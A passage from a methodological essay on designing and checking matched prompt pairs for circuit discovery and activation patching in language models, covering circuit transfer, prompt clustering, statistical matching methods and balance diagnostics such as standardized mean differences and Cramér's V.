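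Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. For example, in Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-item circuit. But the eighth-item circuit scored 1.22 on first-item questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-item circuit.

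A one-way failure could also mean that the search worked better on one set of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on indirect object prompts with the giver first scored 0.85 on prompts with both name orders, while the circuit found on those mixed prompts scored only 0.73. The noise floor covers variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit, which is considerable. When Rai and colleagues searched for circuits on two separate halves of the same variant, the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined edges. For the seven complete failures, the figure was 30–48%. The 86 one-way results therefore don't show that the model uses 86 pairs of different mechanisms.

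### Grouping prompts before the search

To address this, they divide the prompts into groups and search for a circuit in each. They estimate every edge's effect on each prompt and mark the strongest edges, enough to account for 99% of the total. They then compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers and group similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without using the task labels.

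This worked well for mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although there were more clusters than tasks. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the method divided two tasks into seven clusters.

The results were weaker within a single task. The rule for choosing the number of clusters produced a median of ten, although there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number to the true number of variants, which a researcher with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know. The clusters then separated the variants well in the seven cases of complete failure, with at least 87% of the prompts in clusters dominated by one variant.

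Clustering the prompts didn't always produce distinct circuits. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth case showed this pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

The clusters also depend on the estimated edge effects and on several choices in the algorithm. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. It is still unclear how to assign a new prompt to a cluster or what to do with clusters that nobody can describe.

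### One circuit or one per group?

Reporting a single circuit is reasonable if the components have similar effects in each group of prompts and each group's circuit also works on the other groups' prompts. If the circuits don't transfer, a single circuit can still be the right answer when the question is which components matter on average over a stated mix of prompts. The paper should then give each group's weight in the mix and avoid describing the circuit as one mechanism.

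Researchers should report one circuit per group if neither circuit transfers to the other group, or if important components change sign between groups or matter in only one. If transfer works in only one direction, the wider circuit may be enough, but it is worth first repeating the search on new prompts to check that the narrower one wasn't a poor estimate. These rules are a proposal, and applying them requires deciding how large a difference matters.

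Researchers should choose the groups by features such as name order or template before looking at the patching effects. Afterwards, they can use clustering to find groups they hadn't considered, and test those on new prompts. Splitting 300 pairs by 15 templates and two name orders leaves only ten pairs per group, which may be too few for a stable circuit. Researchers can instead search for a single circuit on all the pairs and report its faithfulness separately for each name order.

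## How are matched pairs built?

Researchers can write both prompts of a pair or search existing texts for two similar ones. In most circuit studies, they write the prompts because this gives them more control. Searching is useful when a small edit can't turn one kind of prompt into the other, as with maths problems and trivia questions. The search methods come from medicine and the social sciences, and researchers have mostly proposed using them to find circuits rather than tried it.

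### Which features should match?

In both cases, the researcher first needs a list of nuisance features. These are common candidates:

| Feature | How to control it | When not to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Use replacements with the same number of tokens | The study is about length |
| Answer position | Fix it, or use every position equally often | The study is about position |
| Token frequency | Choose words that are about equally common | The study compares familiar and obscure subjects |
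| Answer's prior probability | Compare the model's scores for both answers on a neutral prompt | The score comes from the full prompt, which makes it an outcome |
| Syntax | Use the same template | The study is about grammar, such as active and passive sentences |
| Topic | Keep the same place, object and setting | The study is about topic |
| Sentiment | Keep the emotional tone the same | The study is about sentiment, or about praise and complaint |

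Stuart recommends matching on a generous list of features, because leaving out an important confound usually does more harm than including an irrelevant feature. But researchers shouldn't match on anything that the treatment may have affected. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit.

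The same applies to features that make up the target variable. In a study of review sentiment, for example, words such as "terrible" make a review negative. Two reviews that share all such words would have much the same sentiment, leaving little to compare.

It isn't always clear which by-products of a change belong to the target variable. Negating "The food was good" to get "The food was not good" adds a word. A researcher would probably still want to remove the influence of length, since length isn't part of what "not" means. "The food was very good" matches the length of the negated sentence, but it adds emphasis. The researcher has to decide which by-products to control for, and should report that decision.

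### Changing one slot in a template

A template for the indirect object task might be "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [giver] gave a [object] to". Building a pair from it takes six steps:

1. Choose the slot that sets the target variable, here the giver.
2. Fill the other slots, and use the same words in both prompts.
3. Fill the chosen slot with two values that have the same number of tokens and are about equally common.
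4. Split both prompts into tokens and check that every unchanged word has the same position in each.
5. Check that the correct answer changes as intended.
6. Repeat with new words and other templates.

The fourth step matters because gradient methods such as EAP-IG subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. If the giver's name is one token in the clean prompt and two in the corrupted prompt, every later word in the corrupted prompt shifts by one position, and the method compares "a" in the clean prompt with "gave" in the corrupted one.

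Sometimes one change requires others to keep the prompt consistent. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied prompts that contain facts, rules and worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and keeps a running list of the facts it has proved. To change which fact the model selects next, they altered a fact and made the same change in the running list.

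Another of their five edits tests how the model decides to stop selecting facts. In the clean prompt, a rule needs only fact A, so the model should stop after selecting A. In the corrupted prompt, that rule needs an unproved fact, and a different rule now needs A and a second proved fact, so the model should go on to select the second fact. The two prompts have the same format and length, but the edit changes two rules. Nguyen and colleagues patched the positions of both rules together to find the heads that read them, so this test can't show which rule a head was reading.

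### Counterbalancing and crossing

A researcher can't remove some nuisance features, such as an answer's position in a list. Rosenbaum (2020), in *Modern Algorithms for Matching in Observational Studies*, gives the example of a farmer's field, where two plots must be in different places. The farmer can still avoid giving one treatment to all the northern plots. A Latin square does this by using each treatment once in every row and column.

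The same design works for multiple-choice prompts:

| Version | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each letter appears once in each place. If the researcher also puts the right answer in each of the four places in turn, the 16 resulting prompts contain every combination of the answer's letter and place exactly once. The unusual label orders could make the questions harder, as random letters did for the small models in the MIB benchmark, so accuracy is worth checking for each version.

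Factorial crossing combines every value of the target variable with every value of a nuisance feature. For the indirect object task, crossing the giver with the order of the names gives four prompts:

| Order in the first clause | John gives | Mary gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Answer: Mary | Answer: John |
| John and Mary | Answer: Mary | Answer: John |

Each row is a contrast pair in which only the giver changes. Suppose patching a head has an effect of −3 in the first row and −1 in the second. The average is −2, but the separate effects also show that the head matters more when Mary's name comes first.

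The number of pairs grows quickly as more features are crossed. Fifteen templates, two name orders, three levels of name frequency and two prompt lengths make 180 combinations, or 1,800 pairs at ten per combination. A reasonable compromise is to cross the features that seem most likely to change the mechanism, and to balance or randomize the rest.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used crossed prompts to study gender bias. Each sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model must say which profession the pronoun refers to. Each template has four versions, combining a male or female pronoun with an answer that fits or contradicts the stereotype. They looked for the circuit behind wrong answers in one of these versions. Because different corrupted prompts would reveal different components, they replaced activations with averages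 over all four versions instead of using a single corrupted prompt.

### Prompts of unequal length

The two prompts in a pair can line up token by token even when different pairs have different lengths. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" has a shorter subject than the same sentence about the Black Plague, so the fifth token doesn't play the same role in both. Many automatic methods avoid this problem by adding up each edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues show that this loses information. An edge that scores 5 at one position and −5 at another totals 0, although it matters at both.

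Two rankings of GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect object task, one with such cancellation and one without, differed by 17.1% in their top 1% of edges. Rankings made with the same method on different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9% in their top 1%.

Their solution is a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" and "start year". The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over the prompts:

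$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $e$ is an edge between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ contains the matching edges between tokens in prompt $x$. For example, suppose the edge from the subject to the last token scores 0.4 in a prompt with the subject "war", and the edges from the two tokens of a longer subject score 0.3 and 0.2 in a second prompt. The edge between the spans then scores (0.4 + (0.3 + 0.2)) / 2 = 0.45. Because the scores within a span are added, a longer span can still score higher just because it has more tokens.

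On the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same length, separating positions gave circuits with similar faithfulness and orders of magnitude fewer edges. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schema and label the tokens. They accepted a schema if it fitted at least 80% of a sample of prompts. They accepted a dataset's labelling if at least 90% of its prompts were valid, meaning that the spans were in the right order and every token was in exactly one span. Validity doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

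The labelling model also needed information about which tokens affected the studied model's output. Without it, the labelling model put all four digits of the start year in one span. Adding this information led the labelling model to separate the first two digits from the last two, as a human had done, and the small circuits became more faithful.

A schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which complicates counterbalancing. If the spans are "answer" and "giver", prompts with the two name orders don't fit one schema. The researcher can analyse the two orders separately, or label the spans "first name" and "second name", in which case each span mixes two roles. A schema also doesn't align the two prompts within a pair, which must still be the same length for gradient methods.

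### Automatic checks before patching

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that automates much of this work. The user supplies a table of data and templates that refer to its columns, and the library builds a pair from each row. By default, it drops pairs whose prompts differ in token count. It can instead pad the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens, but Seth and colleagues prefer dropping pairs because padding can create false signals.

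CircuitKIT can check a dataset before the user spends compute on a search. It has eight core checks, which cover these questions, among others:

- Do the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens?
- Is each answer a single token?
- Does the model answer correctly often enough?
- Is there a clear logit difference to explain?
- Are the answers balanced between classes?
- Are the pairs unique?

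The result is green, yellow or red. Yellow means the circuit may be noisy, and red means the data are unsuitable. Green means the search can run properly, but the pairs may still have confounds, because none of the checks that Seth and colleagues list compares word frequency, topic or sentiment.

One test of the library used a table of 334 rows with harmful requests as clean prompts, harmless requests as corrupted prompts, and yes/no answers. The length filter kept 265 rows. The resulting circuit recovered 85% of the difference between clean and corrupted prompts in the model's tendency to refuse. But harmful and harmless requests of equal length can still differ in topic and vocabulary, so some of the circuit may respond to those differences.

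If the user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can write the corrupted ones. It can replace a named person or place with another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. These edits control only some features. For example, replacing a noun with another single-token noun keeps the length and grammar, but the new noun may be much rarer. The edits also need sentences with a recognizable structure, and Seth and colleagues warn that safety-related prompts may contain nothing the edits can change. They haven't yet confirmed that automatically generated pairs work well on several well-known safety datasets.

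### Selecting pairs from existing text

A researcher with 200 reasoning questions and 10,000 recall questions might want to pair each reasoning question with a similar recall question. The simplest method is exact matching, which pairs texts that agree on every nuisance feature and drops the rest. It suits features with few possible values, such as the number of answer options, but quickly runs out of matches as the number of features grows. Stuart describes a 1947 study of 671 treated people and 523 controls in which exact matching on six characteristics produced only 23 pairs.

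Coarsened exact matching relaxes this requirement:

1. Divide each feature into bins, such as 30–39 tokens and 40–49 tokens.
2. Put texts that share a bin on every feature into the same cell.
3. Drop cells that contain texts from only one group.
4. Pair texts within each cell, or weight them so that both groups have the same share in every cell.

Coarsened exact matching suits prompts when two or three features matter most and small differences in them are harmless. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, objects that the name hides the differences within bins. If the reasoning questions in the 30–39 bin average 37 tokens and the recall questions average 32, collecting more questions won't remove the five-token gap. Narrower bins reduce the gap but leave more cells, or combinations of bins, with prompts from only one group. Six features with ten bins each give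 a million possible cells.

Nearest-neighbour matching, which doesn't use bins, pairs each reasoning question in turn with the closest unused recall question. It drops the reasoning question if the distance exceeds a limit called a caliper. The order can matter. Suppose two reasoning questions have 30 and 36 tokens, and the available recall questions have 20 and 35. Starting with the 30-token question uses up the 35-token one, which leaves gaps of 5 and 16. Optimal matching minimises the total gap across all pairs, which gives gaps of 10 and 1. Stuart reports that optimal matching usually doesn't improve the balance between the groups as a whole, but does produce closer pairs. Closer pairs are especially useful for patching, which copies activations from one member of a pair to the other.

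With several features, the researcher needs a single distance. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D_{ij} = (X_i - X_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (X_i - X_j)$$

where $X_i$ lists the features of text $i$ and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances. If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each difference by its standard deviation, squaring it and adding the results. A gap of 10 tokens with a standard deviation of 20 contributes 0.25, and a gap of one standard deviation in word frequency contributes 1. Stuart says that the distance works well with fewer than eight features but less well if they are far from normally distributed. Word frequencies are very uneven, so taking their logarithms first would help.

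A propensity score reduces the whole list of nuisance features to one number. For prompts, the researcher would train a classifier to predict from those features whether a text is a reasoning question, then pair texts with similar predicted probabilities. The classifier usually works with log-odds, and a common caliper, or maximum difference allowed within a pair, is 0.25 standard deviations of the log-odds. Two texts with the same score can still differ a lot, as when a long text with common words is paired with a short text with rare ones.

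Wan argues that such differences are due to chance and cancel out over many pairs. In Wan's simulations, propensity scores balanced the groups better than coarsened matching. King and Nielsen had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, but Wan says that their measure, based on Mahalanobis distance, wrongly counts chance differences as imbalance. Cancellation is enough when comparing group averages, as in computing a steering vector. It may not be enough for patching, because each pair's own differences affect its scores, and those effects may not cancel, especially if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. When choosing pairs for patching, it is therefore better to use a propensity score alongside other restrictions than on its own.

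Fine balance is useful for a feature with many categories, such as topic. It requires the two groups to have the same number of texts in each category, but paired texts don't have to share a category. If 40 of the reasoning questions are about sport, 40 of the selected recall questions must be too, whichever questions they are paired with. Like the propensity score, it helps more with group averages than with individual pairs.

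Researchers often combine these methods. Rosenbaum matched 49 young people who took antidepressants with 490 who did not, ten for each. The pairs had to agree on gender and have similar propensity scores. Among the permitted pairs, Rosenbaum minimized the total distance and kept the groups as close as possible to fine balance over 24 combinations of age, gender and tobacco exposure. Researchers matching prompts could require the same token count, use a caliper on word frequency and balance the topics. They can try several designs and keep the best, as long as they choose before seeing any patching effects.

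### Reasoning questions and recall questions

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, shows how far length matching can go with real datasets. Nabi tested whether a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, separates reasoning questions from factual recall questions. The study first compared maths problems from the MATH-500 dataset with trivia questions from the PopQA dataset. The maths problems were much longer, so a classifier given only the token count separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

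Nabi then paired questions of almost equal length. This removed the difference but left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe reliably. Nabi added two larger datasets, which brought the total to 160,624 questions, or 97,477 without duplicates. Matching the two groups by length, in bins ten tokens wide, gave 200 questions of each kind.

| Method | Examples | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|
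| No matching | Not stated | 0.994 |
| Strict pairs, two datasets | 20 | Not stated |
| Ten-token bins, four datasets | 400 | 0.66 |

The increase from 20 to 400 comes from a far larger pool of questions as well as from the bins. Nabi doesn't report how many strict pairs the larger pool would have given. The remaining 0.66 is what one would expect if reasoning questions still tended to be longer within each bin.

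Vocabulary was a bigger problem. A classifier that used only the words in the 400 questions reached 0.99. The best single direction in the model's activations reached 1.00, which Nabi takes as evidence that the activations contain more than vocabulary. But the gap is only 0.01, and activations also carry information about word order and format, so the direction may mostly separate maths problems from trivia. Nabi acknowledges that vocabulary remains a confound.

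Nabi suggests also matching on the word classifier's score, which requires more data. Doing so would probably leave very few questions. Stuart warns that if a variable almost completely predicts the treatment, it may be impossible to separate their effects with the data. For example, if all heavy drug users in a study also drink heavily, no matching method can isolate the effect of the drugs. It would be better here to write new questions, with reasoning and recall versions that cover the same subjects in similar words.

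This is a study by one independent researcher of one small model, and it concerns directions in activations, not circuits.

### Better balance or more pairs?

Stricter matching gives closer pairs but fewer of them. In *The Balance-Sample Size Frontier in Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, King, Lucas and Nielsen propose calculating the best possible balance for every sample size, which they call the matching frontier, and choosing from the results. For example, suppose five candidate pairs have length gaps of 0, 1, 2, 8 and 15 tokens. Keeping all five gives an average gap of 5.2, dropping the worst gives 2.75, and dropping the worst two gives 1. Dropping a third would reduce the average only to 0.5, so keeping three pairs may be sensible.

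More pairs make an estimate more precise, but they don't remove a confound. Researchers who can write more prompts should therefore usually match strictly and write enough to replace the pairs they discard. Those who depend on existing text may have to accept some imbalance and report it.

Stricter matching also narrows the population that the result describes. Hu and He (2026), in *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)*, propose reporting how much it narrows. They sort people into cells and, before dropping anyone, report the share of the treated group in cells with no controls. In a circuit study, if 30 of 200 reasoning questions have no recall question in their cell, the share is 15%. A cell can also have too few controls to match every treated person in it, so they report the final number of matches separately. Both figures would be easy to add to a paper on circuits, along with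 a description of the prompts that had no match.

### Are matched prompts too artificial?

Tightly matched prompts tend to be short, repetitive sentences, unlike what people would type into a chatbot. Haklay and colleagues note that realistic datasets are much less uniform. Seth and colleagues prefer to start from the user's own examples because rewriting them may change the behaviour under study. A circuit found on one variant of a task may also fail on another, as Rai and colleagues often found.

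Matching requires similarity only within a pair. One pair can be about Mary and John in a shop, and the next can be a long email about two colleagues and a contract. Using many templates makes the set more varied without making the prompts within a pair less similar. The narrowness that Rai and colleagues found is a reason to write more kinds of pairs, not to match prompts less closely.

Circuits found with artificial prompts can also matter on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues used synthetic puzzles about letters to find their reasoning heads. Removing those heads sharply reduced performance on two established logical reasoning datasets, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Performance on a general knowledge test also fell, though less, so the heads aren't used only for reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads do the same thing on these tests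 as they do in the puzzles.

The objection is stronger when matching makes a prompt strange. Filler words, unusual labels or an unlikely name can equalize the token count but also change how the model processes the sentence. In that case, it is better to drop the pair or accept a small difference in a less important feature.

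## How is balance between the two sides checked?

A researcher has to measure a small difference in length before accepting it. After matching treated and untreated groups, medical researchers compare them on age, income and similar features before looking at outcomes. A researcher can compare clean and corrupted prompts in the same way, using nuisance features such as length and word frequency. Stuart recommends several checks because no single number covers every kind of difference.

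### The standardized mean difference

The most common measure divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation, which describes the typical spread within the groups:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{clean}}^2 + s_{\text{corr}}^2\right)$$

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference between the two sides' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Suppose the clean prompts average 16.2 tokens with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the corrupted prompts average 15.6 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The pooled standard deviation is √((2.1² + 1.9²)/2) = 2.0, so the SMD is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation puts features with different units, such as length and word frequency, on the same scale.

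Stuart instead divides by the treated group's standard deviation, and uses the same divisor before and after matching. Keeping the divisor fixed matters because matching often makes the groups less varied. Suppose matching reduces the gap from 2 tokens to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 8 to 2. If the divisor is recomputed after matching, the SMD rises from 0.25 to 0.30 even though the gap has shrunk. Keeping the divisor at 8 gives an SMD of 0.075 after matching.

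Prompts from a single template may hardly vary in length. If every clean prompt has 15 tokens and every corrupted prompt has 16, the standard deviation is zero and the SMD is undefined. The difference in tokens is therefore worth reporting as well.

### How large a difference is too large?

Researchers use several cut-offs. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* treats an SMD below 0.1 as negligible. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) sets the limit at 0.2, citing a textbook by Imbens and Rubin. Stuart gives 0.25, from a 2001 paper by Rubin.

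Whether a dataset passes can depend on the threshold. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) compares two matched groups of 1,767 Korean Wikipedia articles and describes differences below 0.1 as excellent and below 0.25 as acceptable. The largest difference was 0.153, in the share of articles about history and society. This is acceptable by that standard but would narrowly fail the 0.15 limit in *Secondhand Stress* (2026), a study of online communities.

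None of these numbers comes from research on prompts. Rubin's 0.25 is about when a regression can reliably correct for the remaining differences, and most patching studies make no such correction. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (Kaul and Kim, 2025) notes that researchers adopted 0.1 in matching studies even though the right value depends on the problem.

How much an imbalance matters depends on how strongly the feature influences the outcome. If the outcome is a linear function of the features, each feature adds an error equal to its imbalance times its influence. Suppose each token of difference in length changes one head's patching effect by 0.5 and has no influence on another's. An average length gap of 0.6 tokens between the two sides then shifts the first head's average effect by 0.3 and leaves the second's unchanged. The same imbalance can therefore be harmless for most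 components but serious for a few.

A paper should report the largest imbalance as well as the average, because averaging over many features can hide a large imbalance in one of them. Before matching, the 518 features in *Secondhand Stress* had an average absolute SMD of only 0.026, but the largest was 0.413. Matching reduced the largest to 0.128.

### Beyond the mean

Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, explains that conclusions from propensity score matching are valid only if the matched groups have similar distributions of the measured features. Similar means are not enough. If every clean prompt has 16 tokens, while half the corrupted prompts have 10 and half have 22, the mean lengths are equal but the distributions differ.

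The variance ratio detects this kind of difference. It equals 1 when the variances are equal, and in the first example it is 2.1² / 1.9² = 1.22. Stuart gives an acceptable range of 0.5 to 2. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments* uses the stricter range of 0.8 to 1.25, and notes that there is no clear standard. Another check is to plot the quantiles of one group against those of the other. For prompt length, this means plotting the shortest clean prompt against the shortest corrupted prompt, and so on up to the longest. If the distributions are identical, the points lie on a diagonal line.

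Two features can each be balanced while their combination is not. Suppose half the clean prompts are long with rare words and half are short with common words, while half the corrupted prompts are long with common words and half are short with rare words. Length and word frequency each have the same distribution on both sides, but no combination of the two appears on both sides. Stuart therefore recommends calculating SMDs for products of two features, and also for the squares of individual features.

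Balance also depends on the scale used to measure a feature. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) reports a simulation with known confounders, which measured balance on both the true confounders and the distorted versions an analyst would see. Balance on the true confounders closely tracked the bias in the estimates, but balance on the distorted versions tracked it poorly. Word frequency could cause the same problem. Two names that occur 1 and 199 times per million words have the same average frequency as two that each occur 100 times, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the averages are 1.15 and 2. If the model responds to the logarithm, a table of average raw frequencies would not show the imbalance.

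For categories such as topic, one can use Cramér's V. With two groups of prompts, it is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of prompts and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what they would be if both sides had the same mix. Suppose 60 of 100 clean prompts are about shops and 40 about offices, and the corrupted prompts have the opposite mix. Then $\chi^2$ is 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. A value of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

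V tends to be larger when there are more categories. If both sides come from the same population, V is typically about √((K − 1)/N) for K categories and N prompts. With 1,000 prompts, this is 0.03 for two categories and 0.17 for 31, so a fixed limit of 0.1 would reject most random samples with 31 categories. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) uses a simpler measure in its balance table, the total variation distance. This is the share of one group that would have to change category to match the other group's mix, here 20%.

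### Why not use a significance test?

A non-significant t-test on length is a poor reason to accept a dataset as balanced, because the result depends on the number of prompts as well as the imbalance. With $n$ prompts on each side, an ordinary t-statistic is the SMD times √(n/2). An SMD of 0.30 with 20 prompts per side gives t = 0.95, which is far from significant. With 5,000 per side, a negligible SMD of 0.05 gives t = 2.5, which is significant. A researcher could therefore pass the test by discarding prompts at random. Stuart cites an example in which randomly discarding untreated people appeared to improve balance for this reason.

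Stuart also objects that balance is a property of the sample itself. If the clean prompts in a dataset are longer, the difference can affect the results even if it would not recur in a new sample.

Some statisticians defend balance tests, arguing that a small sample also makes the main result less precise, so a less sensitive balance test is appropriate. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (Heng, Shen and Wang, 2023) describes tests of whether the remaining imbalance is compatible with random assignment within matched sets, or with a stated departure from it. Such tests make sense when researchers want to treat a matched study like a randomized experiment. They are less meaningful for constructed prompt pairs, because the researcher usually produces the corrupted prompt by a fixed rule, with no random assignment.

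### Differences within pairs

Stuart advises researchers to calculate balance the same way they will analyse the outcomes. Patching works pair by pair, so each pair needs checking too. Suppose half the corrupted prompts are three tokens longer than their partners and half are three tokens shorter. The mean difference is 0, but every pair is misaligned. The average absolute difference (3 tokens) and the share of pairs with equal length (0%) both show the misalignment.

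Some differences within pairs don't show up when the clean prompts are compared as a group with the corrupted ones. Head B, which favours whichever name comes first, looked relevant when the researcher exchanged the names throughout, turning "Mary and John … John gave" into "John and Mary … Mary gave". If the researcher draws the names at random, the clean and corrupted prompts have exactly the same distribution, because both consist of two random names followed by the second one again. But the clean prompt's answer, Mary in this example, moves from first to second place in every pair. To catch this, the researcher has to record the position of the clean prompt's answer in both prompts and report how often it changes.

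Several circuit studies require both prompts in a pair to have the same length. Rai and colleagues kept the token count fixed in all their corrupted prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how models grade text, pairs examples of equal length that have opposite correct answers. Lengths still vary between pairs, so the researchers count positions from the end, which puts the token where the model states its rating at the same position every time. The length requirement and their other filters left 145 pairs for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 189 for judging how similar two sentences are.

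Other studies allow a small difference in length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from contrasting lists of words and drops pairs that differ in length by more than two tokens. This limit doesn't replace comparing the means, because every positive list could still be two tokens longer than its partner.

For edits that change more than one word, CircuitKIT (Seth and colleagues) uses text embeddings to measure how far the meaning has shifted. This check can flag pairs where an edit meant to be small has changed the meaning of the whole sentence.

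### Can a classifier tell the two sides apart?

The checks so far cover only features the researcher thought to list. A broader approach is to train a simple classifier to distinguish clean prompts from corrupted ones by their surface features, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a suitable method. It represents each prompt by its word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts. The paper also tests adding pairs of adjacent words, using sequences of three to five characters, and using prompt length alone. The character sequences worked best in that study.

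Both prompts in a pair should go in the same set, either training or test. They are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so if they are split, a classifier trained on the clean prompt may label its partner clean too, which pushes the score below 0.5. The researcher should also shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier several times to see what scores arise by chance.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this check to 400 prompts that researchers use to test whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Word counts alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with about 0.515 for shuffled labels. Length alone gave 0.595, so comparing lengths would have missed most of the difference. The most informative words included "choice" and "choices" on one side and "write" and "message" on the other. The evaluation prompts were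 multiple-choice questions, so a probe could score well by detecting their format, as Devbunova's did. Noël found that word counts also scored 0.993 on a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions.

A classifier can score high even when there is no confound. If the edit replaces "male" with "female", those words are enough for it to score 1. The researcher should therefore check which words the classifier relies on and decide whether each belongs to the target variable. Retraining without the edited words shows whether the rest of the prompt also distinguishes the sides. Even then, a high score shows only that the text contains the information, not that any component of the model uses it.

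A score near 0.5 is also limited evidence that the two sides are balanced. Word counts ignore word order, and a classifier trained on a few dozen prompts may miss a real difference. No classifier could detect the exchange of random names described above, because the two groups have the same distribution.

For probes, a word classifier can also serve as a baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that one did significantly worse than an activation probe on new datasets, which suggests that the probe had learned more than word frequencies. The comparison is fair only if both are trained on the same examples. Noël avoids claiming that word counts beat the evaluation probes, because the classifier was trained on labelled prompts from the test dataset and the probes were not.

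### A balance check in a patching study

Patching studies rarely report balance statistics. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) is an exception. It compares copying in a component's output from another prompt with setting that output to zero, in order to distinguish components that carry information about the answer from those the model merely needs to function.

Their main task was completing facts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". For each of 500 pairs, they copied the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the last token from a second prompt, the donor. They measured the effect with a Sobol index, which compares the change in the logit difference $Y$ with how much $Y$ varies across prompts:

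$$ST = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer had the highest score, 0.181, followed by the attention heads of layer 9 with 0.044. Three standard methods had ranked that MLP layer between ninth and thirteenth of 24.

Guo and colleagues then compared the original prompts with their donors on features they hadn't used for matching:

| Feature | Measure | Matched donors | Random donors |
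|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | SMD | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Category of answer | Cramér's V | 0.091 | 0.040 |
| Type of relation, such as "is owned by" | Cramér's V | 0.229 | 0.173 |

Length was balanced, but the imbalance in relation type exceeded the limit of 0.1. Random donors also exceeded it, at 0.173, probably because there are many types of relation, so comparing the imbalance with 0.173 is more informative than comparing it with 0.1.

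They chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar in logit difference and in how much each layer contributed to it. They explain that the purpose of this matching was not balance but to copy in an activation close to what the model normally produces, while still letting the content differ.

They also tested whether the imbalance explained their result. When they reweighted the pairs to remove the association between a prompt's relation and its donor's relation, the first MLP layer still ranked first, and its score rose slightly to 0.197. That layer also stayed well ahead of layer 9's attention when they used random donors. But its score varied greatly between relations, from 0.93 for ownership to 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations they could test. The ranking is therefore fairly secure, but the average of 0.181 depends heavily on the mix of relations.

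A more useful figure would have been the share of pairs in which both prompts had the same relation. Cramér's V compares the mix of relations on the two sides, and that mix could be identical even if no prompt shared a relation with its own donor. Whether the relation matches within pairs matters for the first MLP layer, whose score fell from 0.214 to 0.081 in a separate experiment that used donors with the same relation but a different subject.

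### A sample balance table

Length and topic belong in almost any balance table, and word frequency should have a row too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) searched for circuits on a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands. Rarer tokens gave larger circuits with different edges, although the circuits largely worked on the other bands too. Frequency differed between the datasets, not between the two sides of a pair, but the result shows that it can affect which edges a search selects.

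The table below uses invented numbers for a study of sentiment, with positive reviews as clean prompts and negative reviews as corrupted ones. The first draft has 300 pairs. The researcher then rewrites some and drops 88, leaving 212.

| Feature | Measure | First draft | Revised | Within revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | SMD | 0.30 | 0 | Equal in all pairs |
| Token count | Variance ratio | 1.22 | 1 | – |
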